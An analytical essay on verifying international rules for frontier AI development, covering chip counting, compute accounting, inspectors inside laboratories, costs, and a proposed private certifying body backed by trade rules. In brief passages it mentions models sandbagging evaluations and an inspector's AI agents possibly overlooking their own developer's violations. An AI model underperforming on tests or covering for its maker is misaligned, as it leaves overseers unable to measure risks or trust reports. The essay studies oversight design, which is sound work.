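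Chips are a weaker point of control than plutonium, though. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel whose members control an ingredient that nobody else can get without them, and AI has no such ingredient. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers to China, and other producers may catch up. This is a serious objection to an agency meant to keep frontier AI out of certain countries. A body that only verified safety rules would not need to deny anyone chips, but it would need to know where they are, so smuggled chips would be as much of a problem for a private verifier as for a UN agency.

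Inspectors would also find it hard to tell what a chip is for. The same hardware can be used to train a frontier model, answer a hospital's letters or sort an army's satellite pictures, and no equivalent of the uranium enrichment test exists to separate civilian from military work. The IAEA avoided part of this problem by staying out of the nuclear powers' weapons sites. An AI verifier that stayed out of military data centres would miss chips that could do exactly what the rule forbids, but inspecting those centres would mean asking to see defence secrets.

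The IAEA has used its figure of eight kilograms for decades, but the computing needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as engineers find better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that it halves every year, and that governments adopt the limit of 10^27 operations from the earlier example because they consider larger models dangerous. Three years later, a company could build an equally dangerous model with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^26 operations. The 100,000 chips that once needed 116 days would finish in about two weeks. Any verifier would be checking against an outdated limit unless somebody could lower it. This would be a bigger problem for a treaty agency if its members had to renegotiate each change than if they let its technical staff revise the limit.

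Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises another objection from critics, that private companies dominate AI. But the IAEA inspects privately owned reactors in countries such as Japan because the government has accepted inspection on the owners' behalf. Private ownership is therefore an obstacle to an agency only where the company's home government refuses to join. In that case, a private verifier could at least negotiate with the company directly.

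Stewart (2023) raised a more basic objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*. He thought states would act together only once they agreed that a threat was credible and what it was, and that nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis similarly wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk. These objections count more against a treaty than against verification, because a company and an auditor can agree on a test without persuading 190 governments.

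### The employees' statement of July 2026

Agreement about the danger has grown since 2023, at least among people who build frontier models. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and counted 1,224 signatures. The employees warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society might need more time, but that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

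Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. A week later it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to a press release from a congressman who backs it (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). But nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic, and by one rough count the signatories were only about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

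Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, so the laboratories want a neutral party with government backing to confirm that they are all slowing down together. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but his competitors had no way to check this.

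The statement weakens Stewart's objection but supports the technical critics, because the signatories themselves say that the tools are missing.

### What inspectors could check

Some of the tools exist, and researchers have identified fairly precisely which ones don't. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argued that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Krawec took this approach with 24 of the IAEA's tools, examining whether AI has an equivalent for each and how hard it would be to introduce one.

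*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement if either might use all the resources of a state to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes similarly pessimistic assumptions. The main methods in these three works differ widely in the access they need.

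| Method | What it can detect | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records and satellite pictures | Large data centres; gaps in a company's account | None | Available now |
| Voluntary company reports | Little alone; they supply claims to check | The company's cooperation | Partly in use |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Chips that leave a declared site | Entry to data centres | Available now, with permission |
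| Location signals from chips | Roughly where each chip is | New or modified chips, but no visit | Years of development |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Prevents most large training runs | Entry, but no sight of code | Small changes to existing equipment |
| Re-running samples of past work | False records of what chips computed | Protected records and a trusted data centre | Pilots |
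| Testing a model in protected hardware | Some dangerous abilities; a switched model | The model, in encrypted form | Early versions; tests still immature |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost anything the staff know | Staff who can speak freely | Available now |

Krawec gave a public database the highest rating. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day correcting its labels. A database for AI could record new models, chip shipments and accidents without anyone's permission. Krawec gave voluntary reporting a medium rating. Companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add how much computing they used or which outside audits they joined.

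Compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre received a low rating because no international body has the authority to demand them. The lists would be easy to produce, since any company knows what it has bought. The rating is therefore not evidence that an agency would fail, because an agency with the necessary powers could demand the lists.

Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing different kinds of information, and the same method could work for AI. Suppose a company declares 20,000 chips at a site, and each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses about 1.5 kilowatts. The site should draw about 30 megawatts. If the utility's records show 90, inspectors can ask the company to explain the difference before they have entered the site.

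Scher and Thiergart thought that most verification methods would need years of research, but that physical access could often replace the missing technology. For example, a chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This requires no visit, but the chips must resist tampering by a government, and building such chips may take years. Inspectors could instead go to the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They could start immediately if the owner let them in.

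A verifier can check what the chips have been doing by accounting for their time, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. Over a year, 100,000 chips provide 36.5 million chip-days. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10^27 operations takes about 11.6 million. If the verifier can account for 25 million chip-days, just over two-thirds of the total, the remainder is too little for a forbidden run. If better training methods force governments to cut the limit to an eighth, the verifier has to account for 96 per cent. A company may also be able to spread one run over several data centres, so unexplained time has to be added up across sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore thought inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small centres.

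A company could write false records. To catch this, the verifier could choose some of the recorded work at random, run it again and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the records are false, checking 60 will find at least one false record about 95 per cent of the time, provided that re-running a false record always exposes it. Finding somewhere to re-run the work would be harder. No company wants to send its code to a rival country's computers, so the two sides would need a data centre that both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

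They were more hopeful about a method that needs no access to code. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of, say, 128 but only slowly with chips outside the group. Each group could still answer users' questions, because sending text takes little network capacity, but it could not contribute much to a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data.

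Most current proposals for an agency involve testing models, either in addition to counting chips or instead of it. A tester first has to know that the model under test is the one the company will release, and protected hardware may soon be able to confirm that. Knowing whether the test measures the danger properly is harder. A model may perform below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging, and Scher and Thiergart thought the science of evaluation was still at an early stage. A private tester would have the same difficulty.

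Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify rules about data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They thought the same effort might also make an agreement on detecting AI emergencies verifiable, but would help only a little with detailed rules on AI weapons. An agency that opened next year could therefore count chips and test models, but could not reliably check most rules about training unless it had people inside the laboratories.

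Engineers have started building the missing tools. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a mid-2026 account by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot system for re-running work, built around a single rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, another firm, operates test racks that a government-funded team tries to defeat, and the team publishes both failures and successes. Amodo makes the equipment it recommends, so it has a reason to sound optimistic, but even Amodo says the field is still testing prototypes.

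### Inspection and secrecy

Inspections that reveal more about compliance usually also reveal more about the company. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off and consider it the central political problem for some agreements. A chip count reveals fairly little. A competitor would learn far more from the training code, data or weights, and an army may want to keep its uses of AI secret.

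Their technical solution is to have computers inspect the company's work. The company's equipment would calculate a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, from each piece of work. Nobody could reconstruct the work from the code, but if the company later altered the work, the code would no longer match. The company would then send its encrypted records to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded. Computers there would compare the records with the codes, run the verifier's tests, and release only the result, for example that no training run exceeded the limit. The company's work and the verifier's tests would each stay hidden from the other side.

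Some AI chips can already produce such codes, so this could begin fairly soon, but it is unclear whether the chips could withstand an attack by a government. The other option is to put separate devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues thought engineers might develop and install these devices in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take years, and a rival government could not check a finished chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Either way, the two sides would have to agree on where to put the neutral data centre, and the host government could seize the machines.

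### Inspectors inside the laboratory

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't need to wait for any of this engineering. Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American inspectors would work inside Chinese AI companies and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. The inspectors could read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but not change them. They could walk around the laboratories and data centres and question the staff. Choussat and Khoja say that companies already collect most of this information, and that many record employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents would help the inspectors search it.

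Such inspectors could check compliance with rules that can't be verified by counting chips. If governments banned AI systems from designing their successors without supervision, inspectors could look at the jobs using the most computing and ask what each was for. They could also check how long a company lets its AI agents work alone. If governments limited post-training, the training that gives a raw model particular skills, inspectors could read the training material and see which skills the company was trying to improve.

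Scher and Thiergart's work supports the central claim that access can replace technology. Harack and colleagues agree that governments could set up inspection by people comparatively quickly, but they consider it too unreliable and too great a security risk for an agreement to depend mainly on it. They would use it alongside technical methods.

A drawback of whole-lab inspection is that it lets a rival government see nearly everything. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would not change much, because states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat. Spies can bribe or threaten employees, and hackers can break in. They argue that if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon get its methods anyway.

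This argument has some merit, but a spy usually gets only some of the information, often late, and cannot be sure what is missing. An inspector with these powers would get nearly all of it as it happened, with staff on hand to explain it. Trump, who has refused to open American work to China, may overrate the value of secrecy, since China's shortage of advanced chips could explain much of the American lead. Inspections would still need his agreement.

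Choussat and Khoja also concentrate on research methods and the models themselves. A laboratory has other secrets, including customers' data, military work, weaknesses its models have found in other people's software, and details of its own security. Governments could put some of these off limits, but each exception would give a cheat somewhere to hide forbidden work, and inspectors would soon face the trade-off that whole-lab inspection was meant to avoid.

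The harm from a leak also depends on how long the agreement lasts. While both sides hold back, neither can make much use of the other's ideas, but if the agreement collapses, the side that was behind keeps what it has learned. Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's nuclear warheads. An inspector can count warheads without learning how to make one, but someone who reads a year of work logs in an AI laboratory may well learn how to build its model.

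Inspectors at known laboratories would also miss secret ones. To find those, Choussat and Khoja rely on chip makers' sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use. At the speed assumed earlier, about 32,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^27 operations in a year. That is a small share of the world's millions of AI chips, so the sales records would have to be very accurate, and smuggling makes that harder.

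Whole-lab inspection is an answer to critics who say verification is technically impossible, but the claim that giving up the secrets would be a small loss is much less convincing. Both governments might accept that loss after a disaster, when slowing down mattered more to them than staying ahead, and Choussat and Khoja themselves expect political will to come from such a shock. Few governments would give up such secrets to check ordinary safety standards.

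### Staff and money

The IAEA does its work quite cheaply. It has about 2,500 staff and 180 member states (Di Sario, *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, 2026). *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. Around 870 people work in the safeguards department, about 275 of them as inspectors who regularly visit sites (IAEA, *Safeguards*). In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by that number of sites gives roughly €130,000 per site per year.

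Nuclear Engineering International reported that nuclear inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, which is about 50 days each. Their visits can be short partly because cameras and seals monitor the material while they are away. Seals would be little use in an AI laboratory, where staff start new experiments every day, so inspectors checking a whole lab would have to be there more or less permanently.

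An agency with 30 inspectors at each of six companies, four at each of 50 large data centres, and 200 testers and analysts at its headquarters would have 580 people. The IAEA's verification budget is nearly €200,000 for each member of its safeguards department, and AI specialists cost more, so €300,000 per person seems a reasonable guess. The agency would then cost roughly €174 million a year, about as much as the IAEA spends on verification, plus the cost of computing for the tests. Thirty inspectors might not be enough for OpenAI, which had more than 10,000 employees in July, according to the LinkedIn count that Zvi quotes. A small unit that only tested models by invitation could probably manage with 100 people and €30 million a year.

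Governments could easily afford either sum, but the IAEA's experience suggests that they might not pay it reliably. Its members froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's level, which is a cut in real terms. The EU (2026) warned that a series of such budgets would eventually damage the agency's work. According to another EU statement, members had also failed to pay €124.2 million of their contributions for 2025, nearly a third of the total. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) explains that the safeguards department relies increasingly on voluntary contributions to improve its equipment and methods. An AI agency would have more trouble relying on such contributions, because it would have to develop many of its methods from scratch.

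Recruitment would probably be harder than funding. The IAEA follows the UN system's pay scales, which use US federal civil service pay as their benchmark, and leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. An agency could ask its members for an exemption from those scales, and a private body could set its own salaries if it found the money. Either could also borrow staff from the companies for a year or two, which would keep its knowledge up to date, but those inspectors would expect to return to the companies they were inspecting.

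AI agents could do some of the reading, as Choussat and Khoja suggest, and the IAEA is already introducing AI to help with its growing workload. But the most capable agents come from the companies that an AI agency would inspect, so its staff would have to make sure that a company's model was not overlooking that company's violations.

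## The case for a private body

Inspectors need the same equipment to count chips and re-run samples of a company's work, whoever employs them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a technical plan for accounting for all large-scale AI computing, allows the verifier to be either a government body or a third party. If the treaty is the part of an agency that takes years and gives rivals a veto, governments might be able to get verification without one.

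The most detailed design that a private body could run comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries and leave each country to inspect its own companies. They do not settle on its legal form. When they list the parts of the regime, they describe the IAIO as "an independent, non-profit organization". But when they discuss its governance, they say it is unclear whether it should belong to the UN, and they suggest an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership as alternatives. Their design therefore shows how a private body could do this work, though they do not quite argue that one should.

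### Speed and legitimacy

Trager and colleagues say that private bodies are often faster and more effective, but that broad government oversight brings more legitimacy, meaning general acceptance of a body's right to make its decisions.

A private body can start sooner, perhaps within a few months, because it needs no treaty. The International Organization for Standardization, a private association of national standards bodies, has published more than 24,500 standards without a founding treaty. ICANN, the non-profit that manages internet domain names, also operates without one.

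A private body could also hire at market salaries and change its rules whenever its board voted to. Being able to change rules quickly matters for compute limits. The proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set limits ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One proposed treaty would have governments meet at least once a year to review its limit. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, cited in the review, argued for revisions as often as every couple of months. Diplomats would struggle to meet that schedule, but a technical board could manage it, as could an intergovernmental agency's staff if its member governments let them.

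A private body would also be harder for a great power to block. Trager and colleagues consider the IAEA's practice of referring violations to the Security Council highly politicised, and they want faster responses for AI. A non-profit has no member states, so no government could hold up its budget or strike a paragraph from its report. A government could still ignore the report, which the IAIO is largely designed to deter.

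Governments can also move quickly, which weakens the speed argument for a private body. In 1944, fifty-two of them negotiated the convention that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in little more than a month. The G7 countries needed no treaty to set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that judges countries' defences against money laundering. Disagreement between governments probably causes more delay than an organisation's legal form does. So a private body has the biggest advantage where governments disagree, because it can start with the support of a few of them or none.

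In the United States, private verification already has support in both parties. In July 2026 members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to have risk-management plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Government-licensed private organisations would carry out the audits. The bill was still in committee in September, and its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such verifiers, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea, according to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. A similar Californian bill failed this year.

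Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this model, argues that the government should set the goal and let licensed verifiers compete to find better ways of checking it, rather than fix one testing method in law. A verifier whose work failed in practice would lose its licence. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) add that the public knows about the July break-ins only because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. Freedman runs Fathom and Hadfield developed the idea of licensed private regulators, so neither is neutral about the remedy. But they seem to be right that independent discovery was unlikely. The companies that were broken into might have noticed the intrusions, but they had no way to look inside the laboratories responsible.

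LawAI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. These verifiers would also be national bodies working under American law, so a foreign government would have little reason to trust them. The IAIO could help by judging whether the whole American system, including its private verifiers, met an international standard.

### How certification would work

The IAIO's method comes from aviation. ICAO audits each country's system for overseeing its airlines and publishes the results, but it can't ground an aircraft or punish a government. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. A government that wants its airline to fly to New York therefore has to run a competent regulator.

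For AI, the process would begin with standards, which the IAIO would write with national regulators, companies and academics. They would cover data centres, AI companies and the countries that regulate them. They would set minimum requirements, mainly to protect public safety, so governments could still differ on matters such as privacy. Trager and colleagues excluded AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services because arms control is slow and often fails, and because private companies were building most of the leading models.

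Each country would then write the standards into its own law and appoint a regulator to inspect companies. The IAIO would inspect the country, checking that its law met the standards and that its regulator could enforce it, since a country might have an excellent law but no inspectors. Trager and colleagues point to the FATF, which assesses both a country's laws and whether its system achieves 11 practical outcomes. A country that satisfied the IAIO would receive a certificate.

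Governments would meet the IAIO's standards to protect their trade. Participating countries would allow an AI product to be sold only if every country in its supply chain was certified. They could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI products to countries without a certificate. National officials would apply these rules under national law, and the IAIO would only keep the list of certified countries. Trager and colleagues therefore think the IAIO would not need a treaty to give it powers.

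Governments are often tempted to leave punishment to others, because banning a foreign product also hurts their own consumers. A stronger version of the design makes the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a country that kept buying from an uncertified one would risk losing its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen unless a government acted to prevent it. Trager and colleagues accept that this version would be harder to launch, because governments would have to commit to more at the start.

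Some countries could not afford their own regulator. A small country could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies, and its own government would then impose any penalties. This would cost less than training a national team of inspectors, and foreign buyers might trust the results more.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short account of the design by Trager, Kreps and Harack, describes starting with a partial agreement, perhaps among just a few major countries. These countries' trade rules would then give others a reason to join.

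Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's record as evidence that this approach works. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent by 2022. That is a large change in what governments do, but it is weak evidence about how much money criminals still launder, which is very hard to measure.

The three main models for the IAIO (ICAO, the FATF and the International Maritime Organization) are all intergovernmental. The private standard-setters that Trager and colleagues mention do not decide whether a country may trade. Some private bodies, such as credit-rating agencies, do grade governments, but a bad rating only makes borrowing more expensive. Nobody has yet tried letting a non-profit's judgement of a government trigger a trade ban.

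### One country's application

Suppose a country with two AI companies and nine large data centres wants a certificate. Trager and colleagues describe one possible set of rules, with three kinds of licence. A company would need a licence to develop or release any model above a certain amount of training compute, and another for itself if it trained models on a large enough scale. A data centre operator would need one for any site above a certain size. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10^24 FLOP for models and 1,000 chips for data centres.

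One of the companies plans to train a model on 4,000 chips for 60 days. At 10^15 operations per chip per second, the speed assumed earlier, the training will take about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the threshold. Before starting, the company tells the regulator which data, training method and hardware it will use. The company or an outside tester assesses the risks, and the regulator checks that the training takes place on the declared chips. After release, the regulator makes sure the company prevents people from copying the model or retraining it for forbidden purposes.

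The data centre's operator must also account for every chip it buys, protect the site against hackers, and refuse to serve a company or project that has no licence. It must report when a customer is training a frontier model, so the regulator hears about the same training run from two businesses and can compare their reports.

The IAIO's assessors then read the law, interview the regulator's staff and go through a sample of cases. They find that the regulator has licensed eight of the nine data centres and has never visited the ninth, which has 3,000 chips. They withhold the certificate until the regulator has inspected that site, but do not enter it themselves. Six months later the regulator has done so, and the country's companies can sell to every participating market. The country could still lose the certificate if the regulator's best inspectors later leave for industry and nobody replaces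 them.

The thresholds suggested in 2023 look very low today, and they were fairly low even then. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. By about mid-2025 it had identified 33 models above 10^25, which is ten times the suggested threshold and the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 times the threshold, and newer models have probably used more.

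Data centres have also outgrown the 2023 figure. One in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, whose *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as larger. At the speed assumed above, a centre with 1,000 chips would need almost 12 days to reach 10^24 operations, while one with 100,000 chips would need less than three hours.

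A regulator that kept the old thresholds would spend much of its time on models well behind the frontier. Raising them tenfold or a hundredfold would solve that problem, but better training methods might then allow developers to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. Trager and colleagues therefore expected to adjust the compute threshold over time.

### Keeping secrets at home

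Certifying countries instead of companies avoids much of the secrecy problem. Whole-lab inspection would let a rival government's inspectors read a company's messages and code. Under the IAIO's design, American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. The IAIO would receive information about the national regulators, such as their laws, staffing and results. Trager and colleagues compare the national regulator to a "firewall" between the companies and the international body.

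This also means the central organisation needs much less power. It does not need the power to enter laboratories or punish companies, because national governments can do both. A non-profit would find it hard to acquire such powers, so the design suits one unusually well.

Setting standards could still expose some secrets. To choose a compute threshold, the IAIO has to know roughly what a developer can achieve with a given amount of computing. If an American company found a method that cut the computing needed to a tenth, the threshold ought to fall, but explaining why to the IAIO would risk revealing the method to the company's competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest partial solutions. Regulators can estimate how efficient a method is from a model's training compute and test results, without learning the method. A government could recommend a lower threshold and keep its reasons private,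 or explain them only to the IAIO's director and a few staff, as governments sometimes do when they share intelligence with the IAEA. Trager and colleagues concede that an unexplained recommendation may persuade fewer people, and that governments will sometimes refuse to share anything.

A bigger problem is that the IAIO would depend on each government to report honestly on its own companies. A country with one very valuable AI company may not want its regulator to find anything wrong there, and assessors who see only the regulator's files could easily miss a problem. Aviation has some protection against this because foreign inspectors can examine an airline's planes when they land abroad, but a company can use an AI model internally for months without releasing it.

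### When compliance pays

A government that has adopted the standards might still cheat, for example by letting a favoured company skip expensive tests. Trager and colleagues rely on trade to discourage this, and a simple inequality shows when it should work. Compliance pays when

p × s × M > G

Here p is the chance that the IAIO detects the cheating, s is the share of the market whose governments honour its certificates, M is the value of access to the whole market, and G is the gain from cheating. The left side is the trade a cheating country can expect to lose. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

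| Situation | p | s | M | G | Expected loss | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the market takes part | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 30 | Yes |
| A large market leaves | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 15 | No |
| A large market leaves, but detection improves | 0.8 | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 24 | Yes |
| Most of the market takes part, but detection is poor | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 | 20 | 18 | No |
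| A leading AI power has much more to gain | 0.5 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 30 | No |

If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the certificates must cover at least 40 per cent of the market to deter this country, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 is 20. If a large market leaves and coverage falls from 60 to 30 per cent, cheating becomes worthwhile for a country that had been complying. That country may then leave too, and its market no longer counts towards the penalty for the next country. Trager and colleagues warn that, in the stronger version of their design, the departure of one of a few key markets could start such a cascade.

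Better detection can make up for a smaller coalition, as the third case shows. But the IAIO protects company secrets by staying out of the laboratories, which probably lowers its chance of detecting cheating. If p falls from 0.5 to 0.3, cheating is worthwhile even when 60 per cent of the market takes part. Protecting secrets this way would make certification acceptable to governments with AI companies, but it would also make certification less of a deterrent to them. Some methods for checking encrypted records could eventually help by letting the IAIO confirm a regulator's claims without seeing a company's work.

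Trade penalties will have the least effect on the leading AI powers, whose compliance matters most. If one of them would gain 60 from breaking the rules and lose 100 from a boycott by the whole market, a 50% chance of being caught would not deter it, because its expected loss would be only 50.

The inequality leaves out that a government may want its companies to run safety tests anyway, because an accident would happen on its own territory first. That makes compliance more likely. The inequality also treats s as fixed, but s depends on whether other countries enforce the penalty, and it could shrink just when the penalty was needed. If the IAIO withdrew America's certificate, a country whose banks and hospitals ran on American models would have a strong reason to make an exception.

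### Which treaties achieve their aims

The best evidence for using trade in this way comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022). They collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries, and combined the results of the 82 better ones. The treaties dealt with the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping, security, or trade and finance. Only those on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended.

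Some treaties may even have done harm. According to Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with an increase in child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which is not about children, was associated with a decrease. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

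Hoffman and colleagues also examined the treaties' design. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, seemed to improve results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups of countries also appeared to do better, perhaps because a large group has to weaken its text until everyone can accept it. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations had measurable effects, but those negotiated through UN agencies did not.

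These findings support starting the IAIO with a few countries and backing its certificates with trade rules. The study found that agreements about trade work, but Trager and colleagues go a little further and cite it as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. Governments usually want the trade that a trade agreement brings, but they may not want the safety rules, and attaching a trade penalty to those rules won't necessarily make them work as well as a tariff agreement.

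The study doesn't show that private bodies do better either, since it compared treaties only with one another. Treaties with monitoring for violations did not measurably outperform those without it, which weakens the case for a verifier of any kind. The researchers may have had too few good studies to detect a modest benefit, but their results give little reason to think that a verifier whose reports carry no penalty would change what governments do.

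### What governments would still have to do

A private IAIO could be set up without a treaty, but it would have nothing to certify until governments had passed licensing laws and hired regulators able to inspect a frontier AI company. Governments would also have to fund those regulators every year and show their records to a foreign non-profit that might publish a negative assessment.

They would also have to write the import and export rules. Trager and colleagues proposed banning imports of goods whose supply chains "embody AI" from uncertified countries. The list of banned goods might have been manageable in 2023, but companies in every industry now use AI to write software and design products, so the ban could cover most of a modern economy's exports. Governments would have to narrow it, perhaps to AI models and the services built directly on them. Even the narrower ban would be hard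 to enforce, because companies can offer models over the internet from servers anywhere, and customs officers can't stop those as they would a crate of chips. Trager and colleagues accept that governments would have to adapt their controls to software.

An exporting country could challenge the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO rules allow governments to restrict imports to protect life, health or national security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A WTO panel may ask how much the ban contributes to safety and whether a milder measure would work. Trager and colleagues think that well-designed restrictions would probably survive a challenge, partly because WTO rules favour measures that follow international standards. But the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.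 A private IAIO would therefore have to admit participants from some 160 economies to give governments that full protection, and this would slow it somewhat.

Above all, governments would have to apply the rules to their allies. If the United States declined to seek a certificate, every participating country would have to bar American models, including those its own ministries use, and face any American retaliation.

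## Whether a private body could get access

The IAIO's assessors would seldom need to enter an AI company. A private body that checked companies itself would need to, but it would lack the right of entry that a treaty can give. It could enter if a company or a government invited it, if a company had agreed by contract to admit it, or if national law required the company to admit it.

### Invitation, contract and law

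A host can invite a private body to inspect almost anything the host controls, including secrets that no law would force it to reveal. A government can even invite a private group to a military site. But the host chooses what the visitors see and when they leave. Invitations therefore suit a company that is following the rules and wants others to know it, but a company that is breaking them can invite no one or show visitors a different project.

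A private body could get access through a contract that fixes the terms in advance. A company might promise to admit auditors for three years, keep records of every large training run, and let the auditors announce any refusal. If it broke the promise, the auditors could sue, but a court might well award damages instead of ordering the company to give them access, and a non-profit that had only been denied an inspection would struggle to show much loss. The company would have more reason to keep the promise if it made it to a business it needs. A bank that buys its AI services, an insurer, or a cloud provider that rents it chips could each make regular audits a condition of doing business. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, so the company cannot use one to give auditors access to its classified work. For that, they need security clearances and the government's permission.

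A law can require companies to give access they would rather refuse. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it on the Commission's behalf, and request access to the source code. A non-profit's staff could therefore examine a model with the Commission's authority. Companies can also sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the Code requires independent assessments in some situations. Signatories must have qualified outsiders, whom they choose themselves, test a model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they searched for evaluators and found none.

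American law gives private auditors less access. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discussed the weaknesses of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two best-known state laws on frontier AI. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model, but it does not require them to give evaluators access. Bills to license private verifiers would go further, but most have not become law.

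A country can use its market to get access to some foreign models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposed that authorised auditors test models for cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of control, against standards set by a neutral technical body. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and American users download them from platforms such as Hugging Face. Under his plan, the United States would forbid those platforms from hosting a foreign model that had not passed. Auditors could then test a Chinese model without permission from anyone in China. But they would see only the published weights, and would learn little about how the company trained the model or what else it was training.

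Military projects are largely closed to a private body. The EU's AI Act exempts AI for military, defence and national security purposes, and an American law would very probably do the same, so the body would need an invitation from the government. Treaty inspectors have a stronger legal position, but they don't always get better access. The IAEA does not inspect the nuclear powers' weapons sites, and Congress let the president refuse some inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

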